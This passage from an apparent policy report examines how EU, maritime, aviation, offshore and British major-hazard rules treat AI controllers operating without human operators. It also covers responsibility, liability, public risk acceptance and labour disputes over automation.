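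Both routes depend on the term "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, defines it as a component that either fulfils a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. A component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation and performance optimisation don't count as safety functions in themselves.

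A controller designed to run a process efficiently could still qualify as a safety component if its failure would be dangerous. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. The system is a safety component if a malfunction could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. The danger must be more than theoretical in that particular product.

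Independent protection can therefore change a system's legal status as well as its risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of Commission examples, excludes a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. A company that puts a conventional protection system behind its AI controller may have less to prove and lighter legal duties.

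Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The service desk includes AI that detects anomalies in the operation of an electricity grid to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but excludes AI that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. The difference seems to be how closely the output relates to a critical decision, which a company may find difficult to judge in advance.

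The Act's wording leaves room for dispute over whether an AI system that replaces a control-room crew is a safety component. The preamble says that safety components protect infrastructure but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A plant without a crew couldn't function without its AI controller, so a company might argue that the controller is not a safety component. This reading would exempt the systems that infrastructure depends on most, and the service desk's examples of safety components count against it, since they include an AI system that adjusts traffic lights.

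The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Where a company uses the AI system | How Article 14 reaches it | From |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | Directly, if the system is a safety component and the company is a critical entity | 2 December 2027 |
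| Pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | Directly, if the system is a safety component and the product needs an outside check | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, marine equipment, trains | Through the law of each sector | When that law changes |

The best-known rule on human oversight applies directly to only a small part of the industries where a major accident is possible. Nuclear safety is also mostly outside its scope. The directive on critical entities covers nuclear plants as electricity suppliers but excludes their specifically nuclear parts.

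Systems already in use will also be exempt for a time. The Act will cover a high-risk system that entered the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, and further units of the same model are also exempt. Industrial control systems often stay in service for decades, so an AI controller installed in 2027 could outlast several generations of controllers that must have human oversight. However, the Act doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new plant data counts as a significant design change, which would end the exemption.

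### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 2027. Its rules on machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" predate the AI Act.

If a machine-learning system with such behaviour performs a safety function, a government-approved independent body must assess it, even if the manufacturer has followed every published standard. Manufacturers may assess most other machinery themselves. This is a proof rule, and it again raises the question of what evidence an assessor should accept for a learned function.

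The regulation also limits what the machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even in a learning phase. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space, and it must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. This last rule doesn't require a person to watch the machine, although it resembles an oversight requirement.

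These limits help risk analysts because they keep the system from drifting from the version engineers tested. They would also make it hard to justify a safety function that keeps learning without restriction. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so people could dispute whether the term covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze.

The AI Act was due to apply to machinery alongside these rules, but the July 2026 amendment removed most of that overlap. The Commission must instead add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation, and the additions must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what those additions contain. The Machinery Regulation also exempts seagoing ships, mobile offshore units and some nuclear machinery.

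### Shipping: a master who may be ashore

International shipping law assumes a crew on board. The STCW convention, which governs training and watchkeeping, requires the officer in charge of the navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated place. The collision regulations require a look-out "by sight and hearing". Cameras and microphones might satisfy the look-out rule on a generous reading, but an officer ashore can't satisfy the STCW requirement.

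From 2017 to 2021, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, reviewed how its rules would apply to autonomous ships. The review used four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with decision support to a fully autonomous ship whose operating system makes decisions without human input. It identified the meaning of "master" and "crew" as one of the most pressing questions.

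The International Maritime Organization's working group on autonomous ships agreed in 2022 and 2023 that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may not need to be on board, depending on the technology and on whether other people are aboard, but must have the means to intervene when necessary. One master may be responsible for several ships under certain conditions, but each ship has only one master at a time.

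This would require a person to oversee the ship instead of requiring one to be present. A ship could navigate itself across an ocean, but only if someone could still reach it. If a ship spent days out of contact, as the Mayflower Autonomous Ship might, its master would be responsible for decisions he could neither see nor change. The code is for cargo ships in international trade, so small research vessels can follow other rules.

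Allowing a master to supervise several ships makes the requirement to intervene harder to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that each ship needs its master's help once a day, at random, for twenty minutes. A master with three ships would already be busy with another ship about 3 per cent of the times one needed help, and a master with ten ships about 12 per cent. Fog or heavy traffic would make this worse, because ships in the same waters would need help at the same time. "Means to intervene" must therefore include enough free time, and a regulator would have to limit the number of ships per master or ask each company to justify its own limit.

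The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory code by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. A voluntary code can't override the watchkeeping convention. Until governments amend that convention or the mandatory code takes effect, a company that wants an empty bridge on an international voyage depends on exemptions. The IMO has had interim guidelines for trials since 2019, and several national authorities have allowed tests in their own waters.

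### Aviation: one pilot fewer

European rules require at least two pilots in large passenger aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines have asked for an exception to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests on board. A more ambitious plan would use a single pilot for the whole flight. Both plans would keep a person in the loop, but how regulators handle them indicates how they would treat a request to go further.

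The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a safety study from researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in June 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. The unsolved problems included a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, a resting pilot still being drowsy when an emergency begins, and the loss of the second pilot's checks. EASA then shifted its focus to whether more advanced cockpits could improve safety with two pilots aboard.

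The two-pilot rule requires people to be present, but the obstacle to changing it was a lack of proof. An aircraft with no pilots is not necessarily further away than one with a single pilot, because several of the problems with a lone pilot, such as falling asleep, wouldn't affect an automatic system. But such a system would need evidence that it can do everything both pilots now do, including the recoveries that nobody has counted properly.

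EASA's guidance on machine learning sets out how far it has got with such evidence. It divides AI into three levels:

- At level 1, the system assists a person.
- At level 2, a person and the system work as a team, and the system may carry out decisions under the person's direction.
- At level 3, the system decides and acts largely by itself. EASA distinguishes decisions that a person can override (3A) from those that nobody can (3B).

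EASA classifies out-of-the-loop operation as level 3B. One use the agency has in mind is keeping an aircraft safe when human oversight has been lost. Its detailed guidance of 2024 covers only levels 1 and 2, so an applicant has no established way to get a level 3 system approved. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which build on that guidance.

The AI Act doesn't impose Article 14 on aircraft directly. Under the July amendment, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. It doesn't have to copy them, so the aviation rules could still allow a level 3B function that no pilot can override.

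### Offshore platforms and chemical plants

The Norwegian duty to maintain safety barriers does not rule out using an AI system as one of them, and no general rule requires people to live on an offshore platform.

One technical rule does protect human intervention. A platform with process equipment needs an emergency shutdown system that works independently of other systems and that people can trigger by hand from stations on the platform. Under the rules, the control room should also be able to bring the platform to a safe state without using the programmable parts of the shutdown system. Unusually for an oversight rule, the person's command has to bypass the software. This guards against a shared fault, because a stop button is no protection if its signal passes through the computer that has failed.

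Under such a rule, an AI system could still make every operating decision, but the company couldn't make software the only way to shut the platform down. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, has so far been cautious about AI in general. Ringstad and colleagues quote its 2025 reminder that AI is "also a risk factor".

British law on major hazards leaves more of the choice to the company. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require a company running a dangerous site to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Companies running the most hazardous sites must also submit a safety report demonstrating that they have done so. The duty does not set the number of people in the control room. If the report relies on a human operator or an AI system to respond to an alarm, the company must show that the operator or system can do so.

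A chemical company in Britain could therefore propose out-of-the-loop operation without waiting for Parliament to change the law. But the authorities have no fixed test for a learned controller, so the company would have to work out its own argument for the report and wait to see whether they accept it. Under a prescriptive rule, the company would at least know what would satisfy the regulator.

### Oversight that people may be unable to provide

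Critics argue that oversight rules don't provide the protection they are meant to. Ringstad and colleagues find that current approaches to AI risk rely too heavily on people as the last barrier, and assume without much argument that human oversight is possible. If supervisors of reliable systems lose track of the process, as many experiments suggest, a law that requires a supervisor may do little more than ensure that someone holds the position. A disengaged supervisor with a stop button could satisfy the wording of Article 14 but fail in most emergencies.

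The classification examples rest on the same assumption. The AI Act Service Desk excludes an AI system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, on the grounds that the warning only gives operators more options and that a false warning would not cause an outage. The Service Desk doesn't discuss missed warnings. Operators who have learned to depend on the system might stop looking for signs of an outage themselves, and so fail to notice one when the system gives no warning.

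The regulators' texts suggest two replies. First, human oversight is meant to be only one of several safeguards. Other articles of the AI Act require risk management, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those measures. Second, legislators knew about over-reliance, since Article 14 mentions it by name and Article 26 requires competent overseers. EASA's study of reduced crews also shows a regulator taking human limits seriously enough to withhold permission.

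Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes account of human weakness by requiring that overseers be made aware of automation bias. But this awareness doesn't show that they will catch an error, and the article doesn't require companies to measure how often they do.

A technical standard could fill this gap by requiring unannounced tests of the supervisors. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 90 per cent of dangerous errors would take 29 tests without a failure. At one test a month, that would take almost two and a half years, though a company could shorten this by pooling the results of supervisors with similar training and shifts.

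Such tests would also give human reliability analysts a new task. Where a law requires an overseer and the safety case relies on that person to stop bad decisions, failing to stop one can contribute to an accident, so analysts would have to assess that failure. Oversight rules therefore keep some human reliability analysis necessary, although out-of-the-loop operation was supposed to end it.

Ringstad and colleagues also object that the AI Act treats risk as a threat to social and human values, which doesn't match the idea of risk in safety-critical industries. This is overstated, because the Act's definition of a safety component refers directly to the health and safety of people and to property. They are right, though, that the Act covers only a narrow part of the risk in these industries, because its test is whether a single component is dangerous, and a major accident usually takes several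 failures at once.

### Whether the rules cause the delay

Developers can reasonably argue that the law holds back out-of-the-loop operation. Some presence rules, such as the older US staffing rule for reactors, apply regardless of what the operator contributes. Presence rules can also perpetuate themselves, because a company that is never allowed to run without a crew can't collect the operating record that would justify doing so. Even legislators concede part of this argument, as when the European Union justified its postponement partly by a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

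The opposing view is that the rules require a person because nobody has yet been able to prove that the systems are safe without one. If presence rules were the main obstacle, companies not subject to them should have gone much further in removing operators than they have. British chemical companies are free to propose an empty control room, yet they still staff theirs. Offshore companies removed the resident crews from hundreds of platforms once the law and the equipment allowed it, but kept operators watching from elsewhere. At Yokkaichi, the AI controller took over two valves, and the company chose to keep its operators and its conventional protection.

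The comparison is imperfect because a company may keep its operators for fear of liability or because it expects the regulator to reject the alternative, and either reason would look like a lack of evidence. A rule that requires proof, with no agreed method for providing it, can also discourage applicants as much as a ban. The European Union blamed the delay in its own rules on missing standards. Without standards, even a company with good test results can't be sure they will be enough.

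The answer also differs between sectors. In shipping, the requirement for an officer on the bridge would prevent remote and autonomous voyages even if the technology were ready, so governments should amend it for ships that can meet an oversight rule instead. They should do the same for reactors that need no operator action, for which US regulators have already relaxed the rules. In passenger aviation, repealing the two-pilot rule would remove the legal barrier but would not resolve the safety question examined in the EASA study. For chemical plants and complex offshore platforms, the law already permits attempts to operate without a person, and the lack of evidence is the larger obstacle.

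Rules that require a person make it hard to gather the evidence needed to relax them, but regulators can ease this problem by allowing limited trials. The July amendment lets EU member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, aircraft, marine equipment and trains, as long as they first set up a framework with safeguards and notify the Commission. A trial can keep an operator on duty while the AI system makes the decisions, and record each time the operator would have intervened. This doesn't reproduce operation without a person, since the operator may prevent failures that the trial should reveal. But it would produce evidence from real equipment, and the regulator could reduce the operator's role in steps as that evidence accumulates.

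## Social obstacles: responsibility, public acceptance and work

A company with a regulator's permission to run a plant without operators can still meet resistance. If the plant explodes, people will want to know who is responsible. Passengers and neighbours may refuse to accept a risk from a machine that they would accept from a human operator, and workers may oppose the change if it threatens their jobs. These three objections rest on different evidence, though they can all sound like a general complaint that AI should not be in charge.

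### Control without an operator

The worry about responsibility took its sharpest form in the debate on autonomous weapons. Critics feared a "responsibility gap", in which a machine kills someone unlawfully and no human had enough control over it to deserve the blame. Campaigners and governments responded that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", without settling what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions, which they thought could also apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars:

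- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it.
- **Tracing:** the outcome can always be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who understands what the system can do.

Neither condition requires a person in the loop, and having one there isn't enough to meet them. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has no meaningful control. An automatic reactor trip does meet both conditions, because it responds to the plant state its designers cared about, and the engineer who chose the limit knew what would happen when a reading crossed it.

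Tracing responsibility to a person is harder with a learned controller. A company can easily name the head of the team that trained it, but that person may not know what it will do in a rare emergency. Showing that someone understands the system requires much the same evidence as proving that it is reliable.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define meaningful human control for industrial safety as the ability of a system of people, technology and organisation to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, given what humans can and can't do. They consider this concept more useful than the "human oversight" of the EU AI Act because it also covers design, staffing and work processes. But they want people to remain "decisively engaged" and able to intervene, which rules out operation without a human, however well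 the system is designed.

The two definitions therefore give opposite answers about the same plant. The stricter definition also has a practical limit. Johnsen and Park observe that people can take ten minutes to see what is happening in a crisis, understand it and act correctly. If an accident develops in two minutes, people can control it only in advance, through the design.

### The moral crumple zone

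Keeping an operator may also misplace responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early newspaper headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators, and managers had kept the reactor running even though the blocked equipment had been causing trouble for weeks.

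Elish also describes how certification can shift blame onto the operator. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot appears to be at fault, even if the handover was the problem.

Her most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she had been looking away from the road, but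 no one else received a criminal penalty.

Operators don't always take the blame when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of them. Her article is about perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Still, the contrast with accidents blamed on operators suggests that removing the operator could direct blame more accurately, since nobody would be at the controls to take it.

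### A court that blamed the companies

The crash of Air France Flight 447, another of Elish's cases, has since tested how courts divide responsibility between operators and companies. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots put the aircraft into a climb, it stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. Many American news reports focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft.

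A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash in April 2023. The court found that the companies had made errors of "imprudence" but saw no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed this. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reported that the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform crews properly, and Air France for not training its pilots to handle it. The court didn't rule out pilot error, but the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, and that nothing could be held against them.

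Airbus is appealing the judgment to France's highest court. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) notes that investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019 and that prosecutors had asked for an acquittal at the first trial. In September 2026, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026), another Paris court also convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter. An aircraft it owned had crashed in the Sahel in 2014, killing all 116 people aboard.

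The Flight 447 judgment is strong evidence that the law does not need an operator to hold someone responsible. Three pilots were aboard, but the court placed all responsibility on the airline and the manufacturer. However, the pilots had died, so no court could have tried them. A surviving operator, like the driver in Arizona, may be easier to prosecute than a company.

The case also shows how hard it is to convict a company. Prosecutors had to prove both that the companies were negligent and that their negligence caused the crash, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). This took 17 years, and each company was fined €225,000, a few minutes' revenue. Prosecutors could point to earlier incidents with the same sensors as a warning to the companies. There might be no such warning if a learned controller fails in an entirely new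 way.

### Liability without proof of fault

Compensation is easier to arrange than criminal punishment because the law can require a company to pay even if it was not careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that this strict liability needs only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew, intended and was able to do.

For decades, international conventions on nuclear liability have required the company that operates a plant to compensate victims of a nuclear accident regardless of fault, usually up to a fixed limit. The company would still be liable if an AI system replaced the control-room crew.

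A new EU directive on product liability covers many other products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Technical complexity can make this excessively difficult, for example when a claimant can't explain why a neural network opened the wrong valve. A court can then presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

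Owners, manufacturers and licence holders can bear responsibility for civil claims when there is no operator, but there may be no individual to punish. WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on Flight 447, wants prison sentences for the executives of the time. Keeping an operator gives the public an individual to blame, but if that person has little chance of preventing the accident, the punishment is unfair and the plant is no safer.

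Liability can delay the removal of operators. A company that expects its staff to take part of the blame has a financial reason to keep them in the control room, even if they contribute little. Strict liability weakens that incentive because the company has to pay whether or not an operator was at fault.

### How much safer a machine has to be

Passengers and neighbours care more about whether an accident will happen than about who pays. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent measured how much risk people would accept from a self-driving car compared with a human driver. They surveyed 549 people in South Korea and analysed answers that Liu, Yang and Xu had collected from 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019).

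Each participant considered only one type of vehicle. They read a series of statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes" and rated how acceptable each risk was. For both types, the researchers worked out how acceptance fell as the risk rose. They then compared the risks that the same share of people would accept:

| Type of harm | South Korea: times as safe as human drivers | China: times as safe as human drivers |
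| --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

No participant compared the two types directly, so nobody could try to give consistent answers. In a follow-up, 120 young Koreans rated a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. Compared with an earlier group that had rated an ordinary human-driven taxi, they found the risk equally acceptable and were about as willing to ride, but were clearly more afraid.

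Survey answers about acceptable risk are a poor guide to the risk people will tolerate when they need to travel. Half of the Korean participants would accept a yearly risk of death from human drivers of about 1 in 100,000. The actual risk in South Korea was more than eight times as high, and in China it was about 90 times what half of the participants there would accept, yet people in both countries still travel by road.

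American surveys also suggest that people demand a high level of safety, from human drivers as well as machines. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants in total. In the first, with a representative sample of 1,745 people, only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. Slightly fewer would ride with a human driver who had the same safety record.

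Part of the explanation is that people overrate their own driving. The median participant believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Someone who believes this sees a car that is 10 per cent safer than average as less safe than their own driving.

The preference for humans appeared at higher levels of safety. On average, participants in the third study wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. This group then rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't fall significantly.

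These results carry over only partly to industries with major accidents. Few people believe they could run a reactor or land an airliner better than a professional, so overconfidence should matter much less there. The rest of the preference for a human over an equally safe machine could still apply. Liu and colleagues found that lower trust, not fear, explained why participants accepted less risk from the self-driving car. Better evidence from a source people trust might therefore help more than reassurance.

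People also react badly when a safety device causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose between two vaccines. One failed to work 2 per cent of the time, while the other failed 1 per cent of the time but also had a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Participants preferred the first, although the second was safer overall. An AI system introduced to improve safety could provoke the same reaction if it opens a valve and causes an explosion, even if it has prevented several others.

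### What happens once people can ride

Experience can change these attitudes in either direction. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, just after the death in Arizona. In early 2025 it was still about 60 per cent. By April of that year, however, Waymo was selling some 250,000 driverless rides a week. Its passengers were a self-selected group in a few cities, so the service could grow even while most Americans said they were afraid.

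Driverless metros have a much longer record. Kobe in Japan opened a driverless line in 1981, and Lille in France opened one in 1983. Paris opened its first, Line 14, in 1998 and converted Line 1, its oldest metro line, in 2011 and 2012 while passengers kept using it. By 2018, the international association of public transport operators counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. Even the Yokohama line returned to driverless running after its 2019 accident.

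This history shows that people will use driverless vehicles in large numbers and for decades. It is weaker evidence that experience made them trust these vehicles. A commuter can't choose between a Line 1 train with a driver and one without, and many passengers probably never think about it. Metros also run on closed tracks, often with platform doors, and are controlled by fixed logic and monitored from a control room. Accepting them therefore doesn't imply accepting a learned system that decides alone in an emergency.

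Aviation lacks such a gentle starting point, because the public can't get used to pilotless flight at ground level, although airlines could start with cargo. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the Swiss bank UBS, 54 per cent said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17 per cent said they were likely to. Nobody could try one, so the answers measure first impressions. The Korean and Chinese road figures are a reason not to treat those answers as forecasts.

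Unlike taxi passengers, people living near a chemical or nuclear plant don't choose to use the system, can't try it for themselves and may gain nothing from it. They will learn little from years without an accident, because a plant with operators would probably have had none either. They can refuse the system only through politics, by opposing the licence or the site. Experiments about taxi rides are therefore weak evidence of how they would decide.

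### Dockworkers and pilots

Workers whose jobs are at stake also judge safety, and their employers often suspect that self-interest influences their judgement. Two recent disputes show that this suspicion is sometimes fair but doesn't settle the question of safety.

In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work for three days at ports on the US East and Gulf coasts. They wanted higher pay and a firm ban on automation, including partly automated cranes. The strike ended when the two sides agreed on a 62 per cent pay rise over six years and postponed talks on automation. The contract that members approved in February 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but allows employers to introduce more partly automated cranes if they also add union jobs.

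The union argued mainly about employment, though it also warned that automated ports would be exposed to cyberattacks. The outcome fits that emphasis, since a rule that ties each new crane to new jobs protects income but does nothing to prevent cyberattacks. Dockworkers may reasonably ask for a share of the savings from machines that replace them, and they could make that case without mentioning safety. The employers had a financial interest too, and both sides said in their joint statement that the new technology would make the ports safer.

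Safety played a larger part in the cockpit dispute. In 2023, ALPA and two other pilots' organisations formed a coalition to oppose plans to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, and to keep at least two pilots at the controls throughout every airline flight. They argued that a second pilot catches the first one's mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and can take over if the other falls ill. Pilots also had jobs to protect, because the plans would let some long flights operate with a smaller crew.

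The risk of a lone pilot falling asleep is the same whatever the pilots' motives. The European regulator's 2025 study, whose researchers had no cockpit jobs to protect, supports the unions' safety argument for current cockpits. But it doesn't support requiring two pilots forever, whatever the technology, and the unions' interest in employment may be more of the reason for that demand.

Independent tests separate the two interests better than guessing at motives does. Workers also know things a test may miss, such as faults they correct every week without reporting. A company that dismisses their objections as self-interest risks losing this information when the designers of the replacement system need it most.

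Automation can weaken workers' bargaining power even when they keep their jobs. During the strikes of December 2019 over French pension reform, most of the Paris metro closed, but the driverless Lines 1 and 14 kept running. The company had moved Line 1's drivers to other work instead of dismissing them, but drivers as a group had still lost some of their power to disrupt the city by striking. Safety evidence cannot show whether that is a good thing.

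### If the reliability evidence were good

If a company could prove that its AI controller was more reliable than its operators, the case for keeping a person to prevent accidents would be weaker, but it would be harder to find someone to punish after one. A system that fails once in a thousand emergencies will still fail eventually, and the company's best defence against a charge of negligence would then be its extensive tests. Courts already face the same problem when a well-maintained pump breaks. Victims can be compensated through strict liability and independent investigators can find the cause, so the lack of a culprit is a poor reason to keep an operator.

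Good evidence would help more with public acceptance, though the public might set a higher standard than engineers expect. In the feedwater example, matching the crew's failure probability of 0.042 takes 70 tests without a failure. If the public wanted the machine to be five times as reliable, the target would be 0.0084, which takes 356 tests without a failure. With a good simulator, the extra tests would add only a modest cost. It would be harder to persuade people who can't check the simulator and have little reason to trust the company that built it.

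Even if the machine were proven safer, almost all of the conflict over work would remain. Workers could no longer object on safety grounds, but companies and unions would still have to bargain over who gains from replacing them.
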